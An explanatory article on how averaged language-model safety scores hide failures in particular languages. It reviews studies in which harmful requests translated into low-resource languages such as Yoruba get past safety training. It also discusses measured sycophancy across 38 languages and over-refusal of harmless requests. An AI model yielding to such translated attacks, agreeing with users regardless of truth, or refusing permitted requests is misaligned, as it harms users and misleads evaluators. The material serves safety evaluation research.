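# Safety and accuracy gaps across languages, tasks and user groups that average language model scores hide

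## How an average score can hide a failing group

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to whatever a person types. People use the same model to draft letters, look up symptoms and write code, in dozens of languages. Yet those who make, buy or regulate these models usually describe them by a few averages, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it handles safely. An aggregate score like these combines results over many kinds of input, so it can stay high while the model fails in a particular language, dialect or subject. Researchers have been measuring such gaps for several years, and some have begun to ask what a developer could promise about groups that nobody has thought to test.

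### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a method for grading the answers. The score is usually the proportion of questions the model gets right. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes two ways to interpret that score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark. "Generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider set of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that set.

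Most people who quote a score read "430 out of 500" more broadly, as "this model reasons well" or "this model is safe". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats the move from the score to that broader claim as a separate step that needs its own evidence. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the estimate for that kind more precise, but doesn't show that the result carries over to other kinds. One of the chapter's examples is whether performance on English tests predicts performance in other languages.

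### Safety training, and why so much of it is in English

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else. Later training turns the model into an assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests or redirect them safely.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) names the main safety alignment techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model does much of that judging, using a written set of principles. Safety fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with the responses the developer wants. In red teaming, testers attack the model to find failures, which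 the developer can then train it to avoid.

These techniques all need examples and judgements in some language. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that developers designed most of the techniques, and most of the tests for them, with data-rich languages in mind, especially English. Many other languages have almost no annotated examples or paid raters.

Pretraining data is also weighted toward English. Developers seldom publish the language mix, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each text. English accounted for 92% of the texts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and between 73% and 78% of those from two of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 3, compared with 43% of a sample of CommonCrawl, a large public crawl of the web. The models date from 2024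 and 2025. The method is indirect, but its ranking of languages for the older Llama 2 agreed well with the ranking in the mix Meta published.

Benchmarks also favour English, because their makers commonly write the questions in English and then translate them. Takase and Honda argue, based on results in Japanese, that scores on translated maths and exam questions rise with the total amount of training, whatever language the training text is in. They suspect this creates an incentive problem, since a developer who watches only those scores has little reason to look for more Japanese text, let alone more Yoruba text.

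### Strata, cells and two rates

Researchers disagree on what makes a language "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of how 150 research papers use the term, finds several overlapping criteria, of which lack of data is the most common. By that criterion, Quechua is low-resource despite its millions of speakers in South America, because there is little digital text in it to train on. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource and adds that researchers often treat them as one homogeneous group. A single score for "low-resource languages" is therefore itself an average across a wide range of languages.

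An evaluator has to divide the inputs to find the differences that an average hides. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of inputs with a separately reported score, such as all requests in Swahili or all questions about law. A cell is a combination of strata, such as medical questions in Swahili. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of strata. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, so one overall rate combines 112 cells.

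That rate, the harmless response rate, is the share of harmful requests to which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Besides refusals, it counts responses that steer the user towards help and responses that are useless because the model misunderstood the question. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the grader is. Under Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading, a reply that discouraged drug use could still fail because of the procedural detail in it.

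A model that declined every request would have a perfect harmless response rate, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. A model can do badly on either measure in a given language, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how it does on the other.

### An invented example in four languages

The numbers in this example are fictional. A model receives harmful requests in English, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria.

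| Language | Harmless response rate | Share of traffic | Unsafe responses per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 70% | 70 |
| Spanish | 98% | 25% | 50 |
| Swahili | 90% | 4% | 40 |
| Yoruba | 60% | 1% | 40 |

The traffic-weighted average multiplies each language's rate by its share of the requests and adds up the results:

0.70 × 99 + 0.25 × 98 + 0.04 × 90 + 0.01 × 60 = 98.0%

The unweighted mean counts each language once, whatever its traffic:

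(99 + 98 + 90 + 60) / 4 = 86.75%

The worst stratum, Yoruba, stands at 60%. All three figures are correct, and they describe the same model on the same day.

Yoruba barely affects the weighted average. If the model had complied with every harmful request in Yoruba, that average would still have been 97.4%. In general, a group that makes up a share *w* of the traffic can move the average by at most *w*. An average of 98% can therefore hide total failure in any one group that sends 2% or less of the requests.

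The weights also affect what a developer fixes first. Raising English from 99% to 100% would add 0.7 points to the weighted average, while raising Yoruba from 60% to 100% would add 0.4. Unless improving Yoruba takes much less work, a team trying to raise the average will work on English.

Now let the traffic shift to 60% English, 25% Spanish, 5% Swahili and 10% Yoruba, perhaps because a Nigerian phone company has bundled the model with its contracts. The average becomes

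0.60 × 99 + 0.25 × 98 + 0.05 × 90 + 0.10 × 60 = 94.4%

The model has not changed at all. Out of every 10,000 harmful requests, though, 560 now get an unsafe response, where 200 did before.

The mix of traffic can also change which of two models has the higher average. Suppose a second fictional model has a rate of 97% in all four languages, so its average is 97% on any mix. The original model averages 98.0% on the first mix and 94.4% on the second. A buyer who compares averages could therefore choose either model, depending on the mix.

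The unweighted mean gives each language equal weight, however many requests it receives. On the first mix of traffic, one request in Yoruba therefore counts for as much as 70 in English. The mean also depends on which varieties count as separate languages. Counting British and American English as two languages, each at 99%, raises it from 86.75% to 89.2%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that its own method has the same weakness, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight.

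The worst-stratum score does not depend on how the strata are weighted, but it does depend on which strata the evaluator lists. If the evaluator had pooled Swahili and Yoruba under "African languages", the worst stratum on the first mix would have scored 84%, and the model would have passed a floor of 80% (a minimum score that every listed stratum must reach).

Every average depends on a choice of weights, even if the people who calculated it never thought about them. This is also true of averages across subjects and skills. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) observes that two models with similar totals can have quite different profiles, and *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) notes that trimming over-represented subjects can change the total. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) would let the readers of a leaderboard set their own priorities. That would make the choice of weights explicit, but it wouldn't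 help a regulator, who needs one answer for everybody.

The right weights depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict how many unsafe responses the model will produce next month should weight by traffic. Someone worried about a determined wrongdoer should look at the worst stratum, because anyone with a translation tool can ask for the harmful answer in Yoruba. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on a NIST research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how to distinguish worst-case performance from average-case reliability among the open questions in AI evaluation.

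### Why a general-purpose model has no single mix of inputs

Any weighted average score depends on a distribution of inputs, which describes what the model might receive and how often. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the standard theory of benchmarking assumes that test items are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. If that assumption holds, performance on the test is a fair estimate of performance on other inputs from that distribution. But the theory provides no estimate of how well a model tested in English will perform for users who write in Yoruba.

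For some machines, the distribution of operating conditions is reasonably clear. Engineers who work on self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, which is the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a car is supposed to drive. Evidence from inside that domain supports claims about it, and broader claims need more evidence. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars as their model for deployed AI in general. They argue that a claim should include the conditions of use because those conditions define the population it is about.

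A general-purpose model has no single, bounded domain. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objected that the field treated a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) applies the point to police work. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending has one task and a bounded range of inputs, so an auditor can measure its errors and break them down by ethnicity or age. A language model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or triage a safeguarding referral, and each new use requires only a new prompt.

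Relins and Birks conclude that nobody can quantify accuracy over such unbounded outputs. Their conclusion is partly about how hard it is to grade free text, and it is stronger than the argument about mixes requires. A harmless response rate for Yoruba is usable if the grading is sound, but we lack a reason to prefer one particular set of weights for combining it with the other results.

A developer can weight the average by the traffic in its own logs, which may well be good enough for forecasting next week's performance. But a coding company in Texas and a health line in Lagos can run on the same model with very different traffic, and an average over both doesn't show how well the model serves either one. Logs also leave out the people who gave up on the model. If the Yoruba speakers in the fictional example stop using it because it serves them badly, the weighted average rises from 98.0%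 to 98.4%.

The mix of questions can even depend on the model, because people decide what to use a model for according to what they believe it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows that a model can then score lower than a rival even if it gets right everything the rival does, and possibly more, which is impossible on a fixed mix. Suppose the developer in the example makes the model safer in Yoruba, raising its score there from 60% to 70%, and leaves the other languages unchanged. If users hear about the improvement and traffic moves to the second mix, the average drops from 98.0% to 95.4%.

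## Safety experiments that repeat the same requests in many languages

To measure how safety varies by language, researchers usually translate a set of harmful English requests into other languages and send every version to the same model. They grade each response as safe or unsafe, then compare the unsafe rate (100% minus the harmless response rate) across languages.

Because the requests are the same in every language, a gap between two languages can't arise merely because people ask harder questions in one of them, as it could in a comparison of real Swahili and English traffic. But the comparison depends on accurate translation, since a request that loses its meaning in Swahili becomes a different request. Translated requests also omit any danger that nobody thought to write down in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model replying in Hausa recommended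 toxic local products as safe for people, and a list of requests written for American users is unlikely to include those products.

The grading method can affect results even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored 150 cases of translated requests by three methods, which counted 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% of them as successful attacks. The results differed partly because one model often only translated the request back into English.

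### From GPT-4 in 2023 to later models

Four early studies compared model safety across languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) got harmful answers to 79% of requests from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by using low-resource languages, while the rate for high-resource languages stayed below 15%. The 79% is the rate for an attack that combines several languages, not the rate for any one of them. Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the other two studies, both from 2024. Wang and colleagues built XSafety, a benchmark of 28,000 items covering 14 safety issues in ten languages. Shen and colleagues found that models also follow instructions less reliably in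 languages with fewer resources. This limits how much help the models can give with harmful requests.

Later results depend heavily on how the test is run. For multi-turn conversations, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports average harmful response rates of 59.84% with automatically translated prompts and 75.82% with human testers. The corresponding rates in English were higher, at 72.73% and 88.05%.

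*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used the basic translated-request design to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It excluded 25 of its 100 requests because they were about copyright and turned out to measure capability instead of safety. None of the remaining 75 drew an unsafe response in English. The other five languages together produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375 (9.3%), ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The counts for these five languages differ by at most three responses, which is too few to rank them. With only 75 requests, the true rate in English could also be as high as about 5%.

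The drop from 79% to 9.3% is weak evidence for the note's explanation, which is two more years of multilingual safety training. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 experiment, and the two studies used different models and requests. Yong and colleagues also combined languages into one attack, while the later figure is an average across languages.

A model that rarely gives unsafe answers can also refuse far too often. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never succeeded, but that the model refused many harmless requests in every language.

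### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which appeared on 19 October 2026, describes a far broader experiment. It tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company statement (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data is a data-services vendor that sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the gap.

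Welo Data had already described what appears to be the same project in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). The team took harmful, controversial and safe prompts in 14 categories from five existing datasets and translated them with commercial software. People reviewed some of the translations. An automated grader then judged more than 210,000 responses from ten models in 79 languages, which works out to about 266 prompts per model in each language, some of them harmless. The company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure.

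Migone's measure is a conditional unsafe rate, meaning the chance of an unsafe response in another language given that the response to the same request in English was safe:

conditional unsafe rate = (requests with a safe response in English and an unsafe one in the other language) / (requests with a safe response in English)

Take an invented model and 100 invented harmful requests:

| | Unsafe in the other language | Safe in the other language | Total |
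|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The raw unsafe rate is 20% in English and 38% in the other language, a gap of 18 points. Of the 80 requests that the model answered safely in English, it answered 24 unsafely in the other language, so the conditional rate is 24 / 80 = 30%. This rate excludes the 20 requests that the model answered unsafely in English, because translation can't have caused those failures.

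Suppose a second model gives 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses in English. In the other language, 15 of the safe ones become unsafe and 15 of the unsafe ones become safe. The raw rate is 50% in both languages, so the raw gap is zero, but the conditional rate is 15 / 50 = 30%, the same as for the first model. Someone who speaks only the other language should care about the raw rate, and by that measure the second model is clearly worse than the first. The conditional rate is useful to someone who has tested a model in English and wants to know how often its safe responses become unsafe in the other language.

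A model can have a small safety gap between English and other languages and still be unsafe in all of them. Welo Data sorted the ten models it tested by how much their raw unsafe rates rose outside English. The rise ranged from under 6 percentage points at one end to 20 to 25 points at the other, but the models with the smallest rises had high unsafe rates in every language, including English.

The conditional rate can be well above zero even when language makes no difference, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a model had a 20% chance of answering any given request unsafely, and an evaluator asked everything twice in English, about 20% of the requests that got a safe answer the first time would get an unsafe one the second time. To isolate the effect of translation, an evaluator needs to compare the conditional rate with this repeat-in-English rate.

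Migone found that models gave unsafe responses in translation to a mean of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests they had handled safely in English, depending on the model. Llama's 9.3% measures the same thing, since all 75 of its English responses were safe, but it is less than half of Migone's lowest figure. The difference could come from the requests, the graders or the use of five languages instead of 78.

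The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. The company's earlier account put the odds of an unsafe response 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families (the latter includes Yoruba and Swahili) than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe rate in the Indo-European group were 20%, for example, odds that much higher would mean a rate of about 29% to 32%. Word order, the one grammatical feature the team tested, made no meaningful difference.

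Migone reports that the ordering of language families shared by the models is confounded with degenerate translations, in which the software's output breaks down into something like repeated words or fragments. Translation software does worse in some languages, so the data can't show how much of the shared pattern comes from the models, whose safety training may reach some families less well, and how much comes from the translator. A garbled request could raise or lower the unsafe rate, depending on whether the grader treats a confused reply as harmless or as a failure to refuse.

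The evidence for differences between models is stronger. These differences are statistically significant and remain after every control that Migone applied. This makes sense if, as the company reports, all ten models received identical prompts. A bad translation might make every model look unsafe in a language, but it doesn't easily explain why one model does much worse there than another, although models may react differently to garbled text.

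It is unclear how much translation quality matters in general. Deng and colleagues compared machine and human translation directly, in far fewer languages, and found a small difference, with unsafe content in 11.15% of responses for machine translation and 10.19% for human translation. Human translations can also be flawed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native raters found notable problems in 11% of 945 prompt pairs from a dataset described as natively translated.

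Migone calculated bypass rates from the same responses under three conditioning schemes, all of which estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, which makes it harder to use the rankings to choose a model.

A second invented example shows how the choice of conditioning can do this. Suppose 50 requests are blatantly harmful and 50 are subtly harmful. Model A handles all 100 safely in English but fails on 5 blatant and 25 subtle ones in translation. Model B handles only the blatant requests safely in English and fails on 10 of those in translation.

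| Requests counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All those the model itself handled safely in English | 30 / 100 = 30% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Only those both models handled safely in English | 5 / 50 = 10% | 10 / 50 = 20% |

Model B looks safer on the first count, which includes only the requests a model refused in English. That count leaves out the subtle requests for Model B, which failed them in English, but keeps them for Model A, which refused them. Model A looks clearly safer on the second count, the raw rate, assuming Model B also fails the subtle requests in translation.

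The study gives good evidence that safe behaviour in English often fails to carry over to other languages. It gives poor evidence about which of the ten models is best, because another equally defensible calculation ranks them differently, and a buyer who saw only one league table could not tell. Migone deserves credit for reporting this, given who employs him.

### Agreement with the user in 38 languages

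Models are also prone to sycophancy, a safety problem in which they tend to affirm a user's opinion whether or not it is right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, used the translated-prompt design to measure it in six open models and 38 languages. They wrote 150 pairs of prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, which makes 1,128,600 test items across all languages and models.

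The models didn't write anything in this test. For each prompt the researchers supplied two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which of them the model found more probable. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. The score of a reply with *N* tokens is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

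score = (1/*N*) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token *N*)]

Averaging keeps a reply from scoring lower just because it is long. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scored higher. Shah and colleagues chose this method because models often write so badly in poorly covered languages that a grader can't distinguish agreement from confusion.

The study sorted the languages into three groups. Nineteen have plenty of data, 14 (including Hindi and Tamil) have moderate or limited data, and five (including Khmer, Lao and Burmese) are almost absent from the data used to turn models into assistants.

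| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was more sycophantic in the third group of languages than in the first. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which both target Indian languages among others, were barely more sycophantic in the second group than in the first, so models don't necessarily do worse in a language that has less data than English. Sarvam-M was the least sycophantic of the six models in the first two groups but had one of the highest rates in the third, which an average over the first two groups would not have shown.

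The topic made little difference to the size of the gap. For Qwen 2.5, the increase from the first group to the last was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. On safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time.

Some of these rates may reflect poor comprehension rather than a tendency to agree with the user. A model that understood nothing of a prompt in Khmer would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, unless something else about the wording favoured one reply. Three of the six rates in the last column lie between 55% and 58%. A move from 28% to 57% could therefore mean that Mistral 7B became more inclined to agree, or that it failed to understand the prompt. Having the model choose between two prepared replies keeps poor writing from affecting the results, but poor comprehension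 still can. The rates above 70% are harder to explain this way, though a systematic difference in how natural the two translated replies sound could produce them.

Shah and colleagues had two annotators check their translations in each language. The 90.2% agreement they report shows that the annotators usually gave the same verdict, but not that the translations were good.

The paper attributes much of the failure to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It breaks words in poorly covered languages into many small pieces, and in models such as Mistral and Qwen, the languages with the most fragmented words also had the most sycophancy. The paper treats this as causal evidence, but languages with fragmented words also tend to have little training data, and comparing 38 languages can't easily separate the two. Adding language family and script to a statistical model that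 already included the resource group explained much more of the variation. But with so few languages and so many possible families and scripts, some of that improvement would have appeared even if neither mattered.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Migone's, because preferring one prepared text over another is different from giving a harmful answer. The models are also small by current standards, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues defend the choice by saying that people with poor internet connections can run small models on their own devices, and that makers of closed models don't release the full probabilities the test requires.

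### English and Italian

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, ran safety and bias tests in English and Italian on small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most did worse in Italian. Because Italian has plenty of text online and good translation software, this suggests that bad translation and scarce data don't explain every gap between languages.

They also trained the models further, either on English safety examples alone or on examples in both languages. Training in English sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples wasn't a dependable fix, as bilingual training repeatedly did worse than the other methods they tried. Changing the instructions given to the model was generally effective. Because the same method could help one model and harm another, a developer would have to test safety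 in Italian rather than assume it had improved along with English.

Some other well-resourced languages don't show a gap in this direction. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) cites an experiment by Derner and Batistič in which refusal rates were 82.7% in English, 83.0% in French and 86.3% in Spanish, and attacks succeeded slightly more often in English than in French or Spanish. The paper's own tests of Indian languages found an average refusal rate less than half as high, but it describes the comparison between the two experiments as only indicative. Still, if Italian can lag behind English while Spanish doesn't, the amount of text in a language is a poor substitute for testing models in that language.

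Two-language studies like Wu and Brandao's are much less exposed to garbled translation than a study of 78 low-resource languages, but they can't show how the gap grows as data becomes scarcer. Results for small open models also may not hold for the large commercial models that most people use.

### Requests written in West African languages

Researchers can also avoid the translation problem by writing the requests in the target language from the start. Faruna (2026) did this in *LSR* for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala (a Nigerian language with about two million speakers). In January 2026, he tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 requests per language, each matched to an English request with the same harmful aim.

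| Language | Refusal rate | Drop from English | Share of English refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | – | – |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 35 points | 39% |
| Igbo | about 50% | 40 points | 44% |
| Hausa | about 40% | 50 points | 56% |
| Igala | about 35% | 55 points | 61% |

Faruna defines Refusal Centroid Drift as the share of English refusals that disappears in the other language, shown in the last column. The values he prints are instead the plain differences in the third column, so his 0.55 for Igala should be 0.61 by his own formula. Despite its name, the measure uses only refusal counts, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

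The experiment's design matters more than the slip. With 14 requests, one response changes the rate by about 7 points, so Igala and Hausa are at most one response apart. In addition, the English requests were direct, while those in the other languages had added cultural context, so a model might respond to the context rather than the language. Faruna argues that language is the main factor and says the model also refused most English requests with such context, but he gives no separate rates for them.

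The scoring probably exaggerates the gap as well. Faruna's program recognised refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would count a refusal of 20 words or more written entirely in Yoruba as compliance. It counted any shorter reply as a refusal, whatever it said. Faruna acknowledges that the program can miss refusals in other languages. He also documents four harmful responses, one in each language, so the failures are real even if their frequency is uncertain.

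Other evidence on Yoruba is more mixed. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, using human labels. For OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, the share of requests that drew a harmful response rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the predecessor of the model Faruna tested, the share was 7 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English and almost the same in Pidgin as in English. This may differ from Faruna's result because the newer Gemini became less safe in Yoruba, but the studies' different framing and scoring are at least as likely an explanation. Aya 101, an older multilingual model, had the largest drop from English to Yoruba, at 35 points, partly because it failed to understand some of the Yoruba requests.

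## Why safeguards weaken: statistical models and studies of model internals

An unsafe reply to a request in Swahili can have several causes. The model's safeguards may be weak in every language or only in Swahili, the request may be unusually hard to handle, or the translation may have changed its meaning. The raw rate of unsafe replies doesn't distinguish between these causes, so experiments with translated requests can measure a gap between languages without explaining it. Some researchers have tried to separate the causes by statistically modeling safe and unsafe responses across many models and requests. Others have studied the internals of small open models as they process harmful requests.

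### Item response theory

Two students who both score 70% on an exam have not done equally well if one of them sat a harder paper. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each test-taker answered correctly. In a safety test, the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as correct.

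A widely used version, the two-parameter model, gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the request's difficulty and *a* is the request's discrimination. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a safe response is 50%. When *a* = 1, the chance is 73% if ability is 1 unit above difficulty and 88% if it is 2 units above.

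Discrimination (*a*) describes how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. If one model is 1 unit above a request's difficulty and another is 1 unit below, then with *a* = 3 the first responds safely 95% of the time and the second 5%. With *a* = 0.5, they respond safely 62% and 38% of the time, so their responses are much weaker evidence of which model is safer. A one-parameter statistical model gives every request the same discrimination, and a three-parameter model adds a chance of passing by luck, as on a multiple-choice exam.

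Software fits these statistical models by finding the values that make the observed responses most probable. A request that even robust language models fail on gets a high difficulty, and a language model that handles such requests gets a high ability. This puts language models on a common scale even if they answered different requests. But the equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted probabilities, which becomes a problem when the data include several languages.

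### Separating the model, the request and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford team applied the method to MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages that Deng and colleagues built for their 2023 study. The team tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the models were the cheaper ones in their families, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and gave each configuration every prompt ten times in every language. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human grader 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time.

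The team's equation adds terms for language to the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's overall robustness | Model |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English | Prompt |
| γ | The language's difficulty for all models | Language |
| τ | The extra gap for one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| δ | How much safer or less safe a model is in one language than in English | Model and language |
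| α | The prompt's discrimination | Prompt |

The argument rests mainly on the first four. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition.

Here is a prediction with invented values. A model has θ = 2.0, and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 1.5. In Swahili, γ = 0.2, δ = −0.3 and τ = 0.8.

| Terms included | Value in square brackets | Probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 90% |
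| Adding the language's difficulty | 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3 | 88% |
| Adding the model's weakness in Swahili | 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 | 82% |
| Adding the prompt's extra gap in Swahili | 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2 | 57% |

Most of the drop comes from the last step, so a developer should look at this prompt and its translation before doing more general safety training in Swahili. For a robust model with θ = 4.0, the same terms lower the probability only from 99% to 96%.

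Several sets of values fit the data equally well. If every prompt is harder in Swahili by the same amount, either a change in γ or an equal change in every τ value can account for it. Similarly, no amount of data can distinguish a language that is harder for every model from a set of models that are all weaker in that language. How the effect is divided between the terms depends on assumptions that the team built into the fitting.

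One assumption is that most τ values are close to zero. Another is that 40 "anchor" prompts, which the team chose because they behaved most alike in English and the other languages, have almost no extra gap. The team tested this selection method on simulated data in which half the prompts had an extra gap. When the gaps varied in size and direction as in the real results, 27% of the chosen anchors had one. When all the gaps ran in the same direction, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. Individual τ values are therefore best used to identify prompts to check.

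The equation also gives each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They fitted a separate statistical model for each language to the answers of 102 open language models on translated maths problems. On average, the problems' rankings in two languages correlated at 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. A problem that sharply separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Telugu. If safety prompts behave in the same way, some of what the Stanford team measured as τ is a change in discrimination.

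### Models that fail most often in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model give similar results, so these are not 22 independent cases, but the share was similar (6 of 16) when the team kept one configuration per model. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so the differences that made English its least safe language were small.

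About 2% of Grok's responses in low-resource languages showed signs that it hadn't understood the question, too few to explain why it looks safer in Bengali. The team also read 300 pairs of responses from the 22 configurations. Typically, the English reply gave detailed help, while the reply in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

The team repeated the analysis on XSafety, whose prompts Wang and colleagues translated by machine. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern, and eight GPT configurations now did. The team takes this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to Grok on one benchmark, which seems right. The change also means the choice of prompts can determine whether a given model is least safe in English.

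Nobody has explained the reversal. A conditional unsafe rate like Migone's would miss it, because it leaves out English failures.

Low-resource languages still stood out in other ways. The share of prompts outside the anchor set with an extra gap larger than the language's overall effect was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Responses in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili also varied more between attempts, which asking each question only once would not have revealed.

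Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. A question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car in Bengali, and a question about drugging someone's drink became one about stealing a sip of it in Chinese. Of the 50 most extreme prompts that native speakers had rated, six had severe translation errors, whereas about two would be expected by chance. Because these errors are faults in the dataset, the resulting values are poor evidence about any model's safeguards.

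Native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had extreme gaps despite perfect translations. In 12 of them, they found content that doesn't carry over well to other countries, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. Some of the English prompts were also questionable. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and answering it is not a safety failure.

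### Predicting responses that nobody has tested

If the estimated terms capture something real, they should also predict the safety of responses that were not used to fit the model. The Stanford team measured this by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe response has a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two responses turned out safe, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two turned out unsafe, with 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four safe-unsafe pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

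| What the team held out | AUC of the full equation | AUC of the best simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen responses | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| A whole family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 |

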